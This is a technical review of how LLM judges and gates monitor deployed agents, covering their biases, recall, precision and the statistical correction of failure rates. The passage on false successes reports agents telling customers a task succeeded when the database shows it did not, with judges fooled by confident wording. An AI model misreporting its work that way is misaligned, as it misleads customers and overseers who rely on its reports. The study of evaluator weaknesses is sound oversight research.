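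Separating the explanations takes a full grid, in which every model judges every model's output. Koyama and colleagues had 12 models caption 4,500 images and score all the captions, which produced about 1.3 million scores. They corrected the grid in two steps:

1. They rescaled each judge's scores to the same average and spread, which removes leniency.
2. For each captioning model, they rescaled the scores across the 12 judges, which removes the quality that all the judges recognise.

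After this, a positive number means that a model rates its own captions higher than the other judges do. All 12 models had positive numbers. The highest was 3.02, for InternVL2.5-8B. With 12 judges the measure cannot go much above 3.3, so almost no other judge rated InternVL's captions as highly as InternVL did. The measure is relative, so it does not show how many points the preference adds to the original score. Some models also favoured models from their own family, as LLaVA-1.5 did with other LLaVA models. A weighted combination of several judges reduced these preferences.

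Chae and colleagues got a different result by removing the text. They asked ten models to choose the 20 most useful elements for a story from a fixed list of 200 sentences, then had all ten score the selections one at a time, without knowing who had made them. Each model had recognisable habits of selection, but none had written a word. The analysis fitted this equation:

score = baseline + S × (1 if the selection is the judge's own, otherwise 0) + judge effect + selector effect + selection effect

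The judge effect accounts for leniency, the selector effect accounts for the general quality of a model's selections, and S is the self-preference that remains. S was 0.18 points on the 7-point scale with all ten judges, but 0.003 without two judges that hardly distinguished between selections. Those two put at least 81% of their scores on two adjacent values in every dimension.

The two results are compatible if self-preference works mainly through wording, which the captions had but the story selections did not. A language model assigns a high probability to text like its own, and earlier research suggests that judges score such text higher. This explanation is only an inference, because the experiments also used different tasks and models. Chae and colleagues also cite Roytburg and colleagues, who attribute almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions,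 so older estimates are probably too high.

Self-preference applies even when a judge scores one output alone, as in the caption experiment. Captions are the closer comparison for a deployed agent's traces, which are full of the agent's own wording. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different model family, or at least to have one re-score a sample. A second judge from the same family, as Ren and Ahn used, would not remove a preference that both judges share.

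### Labels and prompt wording

Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made a selection, but a label could create it. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues matched selections that a judge had scored about equally and told the judge that each was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.9 and the others 4.5, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. Relative to unlabelled scores, the "own" label raised scores and the "another model" label lowered them.

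A judge's scores can also depend on which model is named as the author. Chae and colleagues describe an experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025) in which naming Claude raised scores and naming Gemini lowered them.

These labels shifted the scores of items judged one at a time, so they are a risk in production. A trace's metadata may name the model, and a judge's prompt may introduce the text as "our assistant's reply". A shift of 0.4 points can change the result for an answer near the threshold, though not for a very bad one. The labels are easy to remove.

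The rest of the judge's prompt also affects its verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human votes on the MT-Bench pairs rose from 58% to 65% when Soumik asked it to reason step by step before its verdict. Soumik also cites JudgeSense, a 2026 benchmark by Bellibatlu that rewords a judge's prompt while keeping its meaning. It found that eight of nine judges fell into always answering "A" on pairwise tasks. This is hard to reconcile with Soumik's own finding of almost no position bias. A plausible explanation is that position bias depends on the prompt as well as the model.

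A judge that scores one trace at a time can't default to answer "A", but the wording of its prompt can still affect its verdicts. After any edit to that prompt, the operator should have the judge rescore the expert-checked traces before comparing new flag rates with old ones.

### When separate scores move together

A rubric with several dimensions is useful only if the judge scores them separately. In a *halo effect*, a good or bad impression on one dimension shifts the scores on the others in the same direction. In the kettle example, the judge gave the agent 5 for tone and 1 for accuracy. With a strong halo effect, the polite tone might have raised the accuracy score to 3, and the conversation would have passed.

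There is little direct evidence of this in language-model judges. The closest comes from Chae and colleagues' experiment with labels, in which judges scored stories on originality, dimensionality (roughly, depth), coherence and tellability (whether the story is worth telling). The "own" label raised all four scores, by 0.29 to 0.57 points, even though a label contains no information about any of these qualities. The experiment does not show whether a good score on one dimension raises the score on another, which is what happened in the imagined kettle case.

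Kiuchi and colleagues' judges differed from the experts by more on some scores than on others. Claude Opus 4.8's gap from the experts ranged from −0.08 on one dimension to +1.17 on overall quality. These judges scored each dimension in a separate call, while Chae and colleagues' judges returned all four scores together. Separate calls may help judges score each dimension independently, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show whether they do. Scoring five dimensions separately would also take five times as many calls as scoring them together.

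A halo effect makes a flag based on several scores less likely to catch a failure, because the scores are no longer independent checks. Suppose a failure should lower both the accuracy and policy scores, but the judge misses it on each dimension 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, the judge misses the failure on both dimensions in 9% of cases (0.3 × 0.3). If the scores always move together, it misses the failure on both in 30% of cases.

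Averages suffer in a similar way. When k scores have errors of equal size with a correlation of r between each pair, averaging them reduces noise only as much as this number of independent scores would:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When a judge scores five dimensions and each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.8, the five scores are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The average of the five scores on the dashboard is therefore hardly more reliable than a single score.

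A halo effect can also make a judge flag a trace for the wrong reason. If the judge gives a correct but curt refund a low accuracy score, a reviewer may look for a factual error that isn't there, and a carelessly designed retraining loop may train the agent to replace a correct action. An operator can test for the effect by worsening only the tone of correct traces and checking whether their accuracy scores fall.

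### Languages

KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, tested whether a judge works equally well in different languages without needing human labels. The method takes a good answer and damages it, for example by dropping sentences or changing numbers, so the original should win. The judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, gave 200 verdicts in each language:

| Language | Correct verdicts | Same verdict in both orders |
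|---|---|---|
| **Hindi** | 83.5% | 67% |
| **English** | 81.5% | 63% |
| **Arabic** | 77.0% | 64% |
| **Swahili** | 66.0% | 48% |

In Swahili, swapping the order of the answers changed more than half of the verdicts. Padding also misled the judge more often in Hindi (10 of 40 verdicts, or 25%) than in English (3 of 40, or 7.5%), but these samples are small.

This is weak evidence about the judges companies now use, because the model is small and all 200 verdicts in each language come from only ten original answers. One kind of damage removes capitalised words, which may do little in Hindi or Arabic because their scripts have no capital letters. That can't explain the Swahili result, since Swahili uses the Latin alphabet.

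The test compared pairs of answers, but a judge that is weak in a language will probably also score single answers in it poorly. An operator that serves several languages should therefore calculate recall and precision for each language. An overall figure dominated by English traffic could be high even if the judge barely works in Swahili.

### Which corrections helped

Soumik's main experiment compared nine ways of running a judge, counting a plain prompt as one of them. Four of the alternatives were:

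- *Swap*: run the pair in both orders and call a tie if the verdicts conflict.
- *Rubric*: score five criteria from 1 to 5 before giving a verdict.
- *Reasoning*: analyse the answers step by step before giving a verdict.
- *Combined*: use the rubric and the reasoning together, in both orders.

The test used two sets of pairs. The 400 MT-Bench pairs are ordinary questions with human votes, which can be ties. The 200 pairs from LLMBar are deliberately misleading, with one clearly better answer and another that is only superficially appealing. The table gives the change in agreement with the correct label compared with a plain prompt, in percentage points, with MT-Bench first and LLMBar second:

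| Judge | Swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | +0.8 / −4.0 | +2.0 / 0.0 | +7.2 / +13.0 | +11.5 / +4.0 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | +4.7 / −1.5 | +2.0 / +2.0 | +2.0 / +3.0 | +7.5 / +1.0 |
| **Llama 3.3-70B** | +3.0 / −6.5 | +2.2 / −8.0 | +1.0 / +4.0 | +4.5 / −13.0 |
| **GPT-4o** | +1.5 / −11.1 | −1.0 / −1.5 | +0.4 / +3.0 | +0.7 / −8.1 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | +0.7 / −7.5 | 0.0 / +0.5 | +0.2 / 0.0 | −0.5 / −7.0 |

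Reasoning was the only correction that never lowered agreement, although only Claude gained much from it. On MT-Bench, only three gains remained statistically significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons: Claude's with reasoning, Claude's with the combined method, and Gemini Flash's with the combined method. Gemini Pro and GPT-4o gained almost nothing there, and the test could not reliably detect differences smaller than 4 or 5 points.

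Swapping the order of the answers helped slightly on ordinary pairs and hurt on misleading ones. It turns conflicting verdicts into ties, which is sometimes right when people also see a tie but always wrong when one answer is clearly better. The combined method includes a swap, which probably explains part of its losses on LLMBar.

The method mattered more than the price of the judge. Gemini Flash with the combined method reached 71.0% agreement on MT-Bench for about a tenth of a cent per verdict. Claude reached 69.5% with the same method at about 15 times the cost.

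Higher agreement with people did not always mean less bias. The combined method gave Claude its largest gain in agreement on MT-Bench, but slightly raised Claude's formatting bias, from 0.68 to 0.73. Reasoning alone reduced that bias to 0.49, and reduced Gemini Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. No method consistently reduced length bias across the judges. GPT-4o was nearly neutral on length and formatting, yet with a plain prompt it agreed with people only as often as Llama did (65%).

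A judge that scores single traces has no pair of answers whose order can be swapped. Asking it to reason before scoring seems a sensible default, but the gains from doing so were measured in pairwise tests on older models. An operator would have to confirm them on its own labelled traces.

### Reliability depends on the subject

A judge that does well on everyday questions may do little better than guessing in a specialised field. *TASTE* shows models two proposals for AI safety research and tests whether they can pick the one that experienced researchers would prefer. Fable 5, the best model in the August 2026 results, matched the researchers' choice on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. Every other model scored within the range expected from guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general agent benchmarks at the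 time.

Baig and colleagues measured human agreement using ten researchers, who often disagreed. The researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their scores in pairs and then revised them. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart on a 5-point scale. They then drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion. The same proposal came out ahead in 77% of cases. Agreement was 83% where a single outside researcher had scored both proposals, but this covers only 50 of the pairs. Experts would agree less often on proposals picked at random, because these pairs were chosen for a difference that one researcher found clear.

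Part of the models' difficulty was that they systematically focused on how well each proposal answered its motivating question, although the instructions told them not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. A customer-service judge could make a similar mistake by rewarding an agent for giving customers what they asked for when company policy forbids it.

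Judging one proposal at a time, as a production judge would, made little difference to Fable 5's accuracy, which was 58% in that format. More reasoning raised its accuracy on pairs from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest, but no other model improved with effort in both formats.

Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the researchers, and cite Fable 5's score of 69% on pairs that answered different questions. With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, so the benchmark can't reliably rank models with similar scores.

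A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough resources, because the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. The time estimate fits the published schedule of 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for every 15 proposals. With more time and better tools, both might do better, and the gap between them could widen or narrow.

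The researchers' first impressions were a poor standard. Before discussion, and without filtering for confidence, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for strongly confident judgments after discussion, even before filtering for large score gaps. An operator that checks its judge against one hurried expert per trace may therefore blame the judge for noise in the labels. In a specialised field, the operator needs to know how often its experts agree with each other before it can tell how good the judge is.

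## What share of real failures does the evaluator catch?

A judge's quality is usually measured by its agreement with human raters, the share of traces on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. When failures are rare, agreement can be high even if the judge catches none of them. Of the online shop's 1,000 expert-checked traces, 50 contained a real failure. A judge that passes every trace would match the experts on the other 950, giving it 95% agreement and zero recall. The shop's evaluator caught 40 of the 50 failures and raised 95 false alarms, so it matched the experts on 895 traces. Its agreement is 89.5%, lower than that of the judge that passes everything.

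Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, so the judge that passes everything gets a score of 0, as it should. But kappa also depends on how common failures are. The shop's evaluator, with 80% recall and 90% specificity, has a kappa of 0.39 when 5% of traces are failures and would have 0.70 if half of them were. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for choosing judges by the average of recall and specificity, which is 0.85 for this evaluator in both cases. The operator also has to look at precision, because the average doesn't show that this evaluator's precision is 30% when 5% of traces are failures.

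Recall alone can also mislead. In Mohammadi's simulated refund desk, a judge with 8 billion parameters had a recall of 99% because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 correct ones. The reply-only judge's recall on faults it could not see fell from 34–76% to 20–26% when the only change was an update to the software that ran the model.

Measuring recall properly takes a lot of work, which is probably why few operators do it. Reviewers for *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of human verdicts on judges' criticisms, spent about 20 minutes on each customer-support trace. At that speed, one person would need 333 hours to review the shop's 1,000 traces. Those traces would yield only 50 failures, and if the evaluator caught 40 of them, that would be consistent with a true recall anywhere from 67% to 89%.

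### A gate that flagged none of 23 defects

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared an automatic gate with a full human review. Their company, Lumivate, runs an agent that takes food and drink orders for brands in South-East Asia. The agent searches a menu, fills a cart, answers product questions and should place an order only after the customer confirms it. The test conversations were simulated in English and Mandarin for a Singapore coffee brand. Most had five to nine customer messages. A judge scored each conversation, the gate passed or failed it, and reviewers read the messages and tool calls.

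In one batch, reviewers found nine recurring patterns of failure. Zhang and colleagues credit the gate with catching two of them, a recall of 22%, though with so few patterns the true figure could be from 6% to 55%. In another batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the gate marked none of the conversations as failures. Its recall was zero, though the true figure could be as high as about 14%.

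The conversation numbers show that the second batch of 100 includes all 31 conversations from the first. If the gate failed none of the 100, the two catches probably came from a separate log that automatically saves low-scoring conversations. In a third batch of 160 conversations, run after engineers had fixed earlier problems, reviewers suspected 147 issues. A further check, designed to refute them, confirmed 85 and rejected 22. Some of the confirmed issues were old faults that had returned, and the gate again let them through.

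The judge detected more problems than these results suggest. Its rubric had three pass/fail dimensions (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and the judge could also write a free-text note about a suspected bug. It did so for 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of the notes described a problem with the cart or the order confirmation. The rubric had no dimension for either, and the judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice.

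The same gap shows up in the 30 patterns that reviewers confirmed across all the batches:

| Kind of failure | Patterns | Matching rubric dimension |
|---|---|---|
| **Tracking the cart, quantities and earlier proposals** | 8 | None |
| **Knowledge and tools** | 8 | Intent, in part |
| **Brand voice** | 7 | Brand voice |
| **Guardrails, such as order confirmation** | 3 | None |
| **Recovery, such as after a customer withdraws a request for a person** | 2 | None |
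| **Safety, such as allergens** | 2 | None |

Better dimensions or even a perfect judge would not have helped on their own, because the gate did not use the scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a hard-coded check, so all 125 conversations with notes passed. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not responded. Another 144 had a response and a note about its quality, and they all passed. An operator can easily check for this fault by sending a trace with a known serious failure through the whole pipeline and seeing whether it reaches the review queue.

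Connecting the notes to the gate might not be enough either. Zhang and colleagues sorted the notes by keyword and do not report how many were right. A gate that failed every conversation with a note would have failed 57% of all conversations, which could give reviewers too many false alarms. They propose adding the missing dimensions, letting low scores on them fail a conversation, and showing the judge how the cart changed between messages, but they have not tested these changes.

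When a gate flags nothing, its flag rate also can't be corrected statistically to estimate the true failure rate. A standard formula makes this correction by scaling up the flag rate using the evaluator's recall and specificity, so it needs a flag rate above zero. For a gate that flags 10% of conversations with a recall of about 20%, Zhang and colleagues calculate a true failure rate of 29% to 56%, depending on the specificity. They present this only as an illustration, because they assumed the specificity and because their recall counts patterns, while the formula needs the share of individual failures caught.

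The study covers one agent at one company, the counts are small, and the result of 0 out of 23 rests on a single analyst's review. The simulated conversations contained more than the usual share of difficult situations, such as complicated diets and cancellations. Zhang and colleagues expect the gate to catch a larger share of failures in ordinary traffic, where more of them are visible in a single message, but this does not follow from their own account because the gate ignores the quality scores for those failures too. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well judges detect failures, though it is good evidence about how this gate was connected.

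### Failures that take several messages to see

Some of the ordering agent's failures were visible in a single message, such as an invented statistic or a reply in Vietnamese to someone writing in English. Others were visible only when a reviewer compared messages. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, the customer asks what is in the cart, then mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A polite, fluent final reply could still be dangerous. To detect the problem, the judge has to connect the allergy with the dairy items already in the cart and check whether the agent dealt with the conflict before placing the order. The judge classified this case as a brand voice issue, and the gate passed it.

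Zhang and colleagues rate the judge's detection as "medium" for the invented statistic and the wrong language, and from "low" to almost none for failures that span several messages. These ratings are rough and not based on measured rates. They also don't fit well with the judge's notes, most of which described the cart and confirmation problems it was rated as unlikely to detect. The missing dimensions and the disconnected gate probably explain more of the result than any difficulty in following a conversation.

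*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) provides some separate evidence that judges have this difficulty. People and judges counted how many turns a voice agent took to recover from an error. The judges' values were often below one, and people's were substantially higher. A judge has to find where the error began and count forward to where the agent resolved it, but it may count only the turn with the fix. The difference was clear for telecom calls, but for retail calls, whether people or judges gave the higher count depended on which annotator served as the reference.

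### Why other studies report higher figures

Other studies of agent traces report figures of 70% to 90%, but many of these are not the share of failures caught.

*Counsel* measures precision. Pisupati and colleagues had judges check each step taken by customer-support and data-analysis agents on two benchmarks, and three experienced data scientists reviewed the 1,131 flags. They accepted 555 in full, accepted only the location of another 289, and rejected 287. About 75% of the flags pointed to a real error, and 49% also explained it correctly. The reviewers could see the judge's explanation while deciding, which may have made them more willing to accept a flag. They did not look for errors the judges had missed, so recall cannot be calculated from these counts.

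The counts can still show which judge has the higher recall, because the total number of real errors, though unknown, is the same for every judge. GPT-OSS-120B, at high reasoning effort, found 362 real errors with 430 flags, a precision of 84%. Qwen3-235B found 216 with 248 flags, a precision of 87%. An operator choosing by precision would pick Qwen3, although GPT-OSS found two-thirds more real errors.

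The figure closest to recall comes from a test of a shopping assistant. In *PQR*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined three models' verdicts on whether the assistant's answers were helpful, and report 82% recall and 78% precision. Each item was one answer to one question, which is easier to judge than a long trace. The test had only 30 answers, which three experts graded together. The exact recall figure is 82.22%, which does not match any fraction of 30 or fewer answers. The experts used three grades, so the figure is probably an average of the recall for each grade and may differ from the share of unhelpful answers caught.

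*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, April 2025), an older benchmark, measures how well judges identify successes rather than failures. It tested 12 judges on 1,302 expert-labelled runs by web agents. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge passed had failed. The best judge, GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%.

The same judge's scores change when they are calculated for failures instead of successes. If 300 of 1,000 runs succeed, GPT-4o would correctly pass 249 of them and wrongly pass about 108 of the 700 failures. It would catch the other 592 or so, which is a recall of 85% for failures, with a precision of 92%. In the shop's traffic, where only 50 of 1,000 traces are failures, a judge with the same error rates would catch about 42 of them and raise about 161 false alarms, so its precision would be 21%.

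Lù and colleagues also tested a rarer problem, unnecessary actions with possible side effects, such as buying products the user did not ask for. A judge based on GPT-4o mini caught between 32% and 76% of these, depending on what it saw of the web page, but only about 7% of its flags were right. For an operator looking for rare failures, the 7% is a more realistic guide than the 70%.

Small samples of correct runs create a similar problem. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, the judge's precision would be 100% with a false-alarm rate of zero and 55% with a rate of 3.6%.

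The share of failures an evaluator catches also depends on the kind of failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that report a success when the database shows none, as the kettle agent did. These false successes made up nearly half of all failures in simulated airline and retail service. Advani tested how well five judges could tell them from real successes, using AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a higher suspicion score to a random false success than to a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65 with any of the prompts, even when given the correct task requirements. The judges rated tasks as more complete when the agent's message sounded confident, whether or not the tasks were complete.

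A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training, and caught four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same number of flags. The judges in this test were from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The classifier needs labelled examples from the same kind of service, and its score fell on new tasks. An evaluator with good recall for unhelpful answers could still miss most false assurances, which is a reason to measure recall separately for each kind of failure. For false successes, an operator can often check the database directly instead of relying on an evaluator.

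### How reliable are the human labels?

All of these figures treat human verdicts as correct, but people miss failures too. Two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators independently read the same 80 ordering conversations without seeing the judge's scores. They agreed on 72 (90%), but their kappa was only 0.61. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, with eight in common. The second annotator's recall was 53% measured against the first, and the first's was 89% measured against the second. Seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one annotator had missed.

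Errors in the human labels can exaggerate the gap between a judge and people, because a judge may catch failures that people miss. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such errors can only have hidden part of the gap, which is true of a gate that flags nothing, since finding more defects cannot raise its recall above zero, but not of judges in general. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) tested this by planting defects in recordings and checking whether the scores dropped. When the audio had the wrong sample rate, people lowered their clarity scores for 71% of the clips and the audio model for none. When the recording was noisy, the model lowered its scores for how well the agent handled accents, and people did not. Each comparison used only seven or eight clips, but the noise result shows how a judge's correct flag can be counted in the table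 as a false alarm.

People agree even less about where a run went wrong, which matters when an operator wants to fix a particular decision. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science students looked for the step that caused each failure in long agent runs. Pairs of students chose the same step only 40% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38% of the time.

Published agreement figures can also leave out the hardest cases. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.67 for locating the critical error in coding runs, but that figure excludes the 24 runs, out of 110, on which no two of the three annotators agreed. On customer-service runs, which are shorter, kappa was 0.91.

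Agreement about the step would not prove that the step caused the failure. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compared human labels with the agent's chance of success at each point in a run. The annotator, who had a software background, avoided flagging successful runs, but in failed runs most of the labels fell on steps where the chance of success had already dropped or did not change. Claude Opus 5.5 did no better at finding the steps that mattered. Only one person labelled the 40 runs, but the result suggests that labels can be good at identifying failed runs and still be a poor guide to which step to correct.

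Human reviewers also apply different standards. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, analysed 2,611 real job interviews that an AI interviewer conducted for the recruitment firm micro1 between March and August 2026. Reviewers scored the recordings on nine aspects, such as delays and interruptions, and separately flagged critical failures. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the overall score. The batch an interview came from explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

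The reviewer who gave stricter overall scores flagged critical failures 2.2 percentage points less often in the same batches. The two reviewers nearly agreed about events such as frozen video and disagreed most about matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. As with lenient judges, subtracting the same number from every score would not correct this. A judge's measured recall would also change if a different reviewer decided which failures were real, even if the judge's verdicts stayed the same.

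In this case, a change of reviewers hid a real improvement. A stricter reviewer joined in May and scored about half of each batch from then on. Raw scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for the reviewers, the rise was 0.102 a month, and scores from the one reviewer who had worked throughout rose by a similar amount. Support tickets about interviews also fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which also suggests an improvement. The mix of candidates changed over the same period, so the agent may not account for all of the improvement.

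The adjustment works only if each reviewer's standards stay fairly steady. The gap between the two reviewers ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across nine batches. That is more variation than chance would explain, but it showed no clear trend. If both reviewers had become more lenient together, the data would have looked the same as if the agent had improved. Having them rescore some old recordings without knowing the dates would help distinguish these two explanations.

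The agent also changed between evaluations. Its largest jump in quality came in late May, seven weeks after the most recent release on record. An unlogged change, an unannounced update to the underlying model or a different group of candidates could have caused it. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without evaluation, the firm's uncertainty about the agent's quality would be as large as the biggest change it had seen around a release. The estimate is very imprecise (1 to 21 weeks) because it comes from only 14 batches and a few sudden jumps.

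A judge's measured recall can go out of date when the agent changes, because the changed agent may fail in ways the judge is better or worse at noticing. Zhang and Esposito did not measure recall, but they recommend having two reviewers score part of every batch, with at least one reviewer covering all the batches. They would treat a new version of a judge as a new reviewer, so it would need the same overlap with another reviewer.

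## How can the true failure rate be estimated from imperfect verdicts?

An operator usually wants to know what share of all conversations fail, and whether that share fell after the last retraining. The share of conversations that the evaluator flags measures neither, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed failures.

Suppose the online shop uses an evaluator with a recall of 60% and a specificity of 95%, and 50 of 1,000 conversations (5%) are real failures. The evaluator catches 30 of them and misses 20. It also flags 5% of the 950 sound conversations, or about 48. That makes about 78 flags (a flag rate of 7.75% before rounding), and 39% of them are right. The same evaluator would do very differently on an agent that failed more or less often:

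| True failure rate | Real failures flagged per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 6 | 50 | 5.6% | 11% |
| **2.5%** | 15 | 49 | 6.4% | 24% |
| **5%** | 30 | 48 | 7.8% | 39% |
| **10%** | 60 | 45 | 10.5% | 57% |
| **20%** | 120 | 40 | 16.0% | 75% |

This evaluator's flag rate is higher than the true failure rate when fewer than about 11% of conversations fail, and lower when more do. It also changes less than the failure rate does. If retraining halved the failure rate from 5% to 2.5%, the flag rate would fall by less than a fifth.

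### Working back from the flag rate

Some flags land on real failures and the rest on sound conversations, so:

flag rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, the correction gives (0.0775 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0275 ÷ 0.55 = 5%, the true failure rate.

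Statisticians call the denominator Youden's J. It is the share of failures the evaluator flags minus the share of sound conversations it flags. Here, J is 60% − 5%, or 0.55. A perfect evaluator has a J of 1, and one that flags at random has a J of 0.

The correction matters most when the flag rate is low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a GPT-5.4 judge that decided whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge had 87.1% sensitivity and 96.8% specificity. The correction changed raw rates of around 20% by less than a percentage point and had the largest effect on raw rates of 5% to 8%. The formula reduces a raw rate of 5% to about 2%.

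### When the error rates are out of date

The formula works only with the evaluator's current recall and specificity. Suppose specificity has fallen to 93%, but the shop still assumes 95%. The agent fails as often as before, but the flag rate rises to 9.65%, and the formula now gives (0.0965 − 0.05) ÷ 0.55, or about 8.5%, which is 3.5 points higher than before. If recall had dropped by ten points instead, the estimate would have fallen by less than one point, to 4.1%.

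Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the general rule for reusing old error rates:

error in the estimate = [true rate × change in recall − (1 − true rate) × change in specificity] ÷ J

Here J is the old value the operator still assumes. At a 5% failure rate, a one-point change in specificity matters 19 times as much as a one-point change in recall. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reach the same conclusion for a related method, and advise getting the false-alarm rate right first because modern models seldom fail.

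Retraining can easily cause such a change, since the judge is now evaluating a different model's text. Suppose the new version writes tidier replies that raise fewer false alarms, increasing specificity to 97%. The formula then gives a failure rate of 1.5%. The shop would report that retraining had removed two-thirds of the failures, even though the true failure rate had not changed.

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) measured how much a judge's errors change from one agent to another. The main test used 35 public coding agents that shared the same surrounding software but differed in model or settings. Each had tried to fix the same 250 issues, and automated tests had established which fixes worked. Three judges (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol) saw only the issue and the proposed fix.

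The judges missed a larger share of failures when the agent was better. On the same issues, they accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed fixes from the weaker half. GPT-6 Sol missed from 2% to 69% of an agent's failures, depending on the agent. Li found the same pattern in eight agents built on different software, though on the same issues. If this pattern holds for retrained agents, recall will tend to fall as the agent improves, and the flag rate will exaggerate the improvement.

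Li also compared 20 pairs of successive versions. On average, the newer version's improvement was 2.8 points larger when measured by the judges than by the tests. In one pair, the score barely changed on the tests (−0.4 points) but rose by 8.0 points with GPT-5 mini as the judge and by 9.6 with GPT-6 Sol.

Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made the comparison worse in 59 of 60 cases. The correction divides by J, which was typically only 0.19 to 0.38 for the judges on these pairs, so any mismatch was multiplied by three to five. With Claude Opus 5.5, which Li could test on only part of the data because of an outage, the error rose less, from 3.5 to 5.2 points. The automated tests also make mistakes, so some apparent judge errors may be test errors.

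Li's smaller test on customer-service agents had a different cause of error. The company policy barred agents from calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this constantly and GPT-4o rarely, but the reference score checked only the final state of the database. On retail tasks, Claude's reference score was 9 points higher than GPT-4o's, while GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead. GPT-6 Sol was arguably applying the policy correctly. The operator has to decide whether breaking such a rule counts as a failure before any correction can help.

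Fiedler found a similar reversal on biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores using human labels from Qwen's answers alone, Gemma appeared 33 points less accurate, and the confidence interval was far from the true difference. The uncorrected scores also ranked Gemma below Qwen, but their error was much smaller.

A retrained agent is usually close in quality to the one it replaces, which makes these errors more dangerous. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) tested a promotion gate in which a model plays the customer and a judge scores the result. Across 25 agents, the gate's ranking closely matched the ranking by actual task success (correlation 0.94). But among pairs whose success rates were within 10 points of each other, it ranked the worse agent higher 31% of the time, with a wide interval of 12% to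 50%. Recalibrating the gate on some agents did not carry over to others.

Rescoring a fixed set of expert-checked traces does not solve this problem. As Li points out, it can reveal that the judge has changed, but those traces contain nothing written by the new agent. Even a change in the judge can be hard to correct for. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) used 40 shared items to convert scores between an old and a new version of a judge. The conversion helped slightly for a Qwen judge but made a Gemma judge's scores less accurate.

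### How precise is the corrected rate?

People have to label some conversations to measure recall and specificity, and a small sample gives imprecise values for both. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate, which in terms of failures is:

variance = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − T)² × S(1 − S)/m₀ + T² × R(1 − R)/m₁] ÷ J²

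F is the flag rate among n scored conversations and T is the true failure rate. S is the specificity, measured on m₀ sound conversations, and R is the recall, measured on m₁ failures. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate.

Scoring more conversations reduces only the first term. Suppose the shop scores enough traffic to make this term negligible, and people label 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, which turn out to be the 50 failures and 950 sound ones in the example. The corrected failure rate is then 5%, plus or minus 2.7 points.

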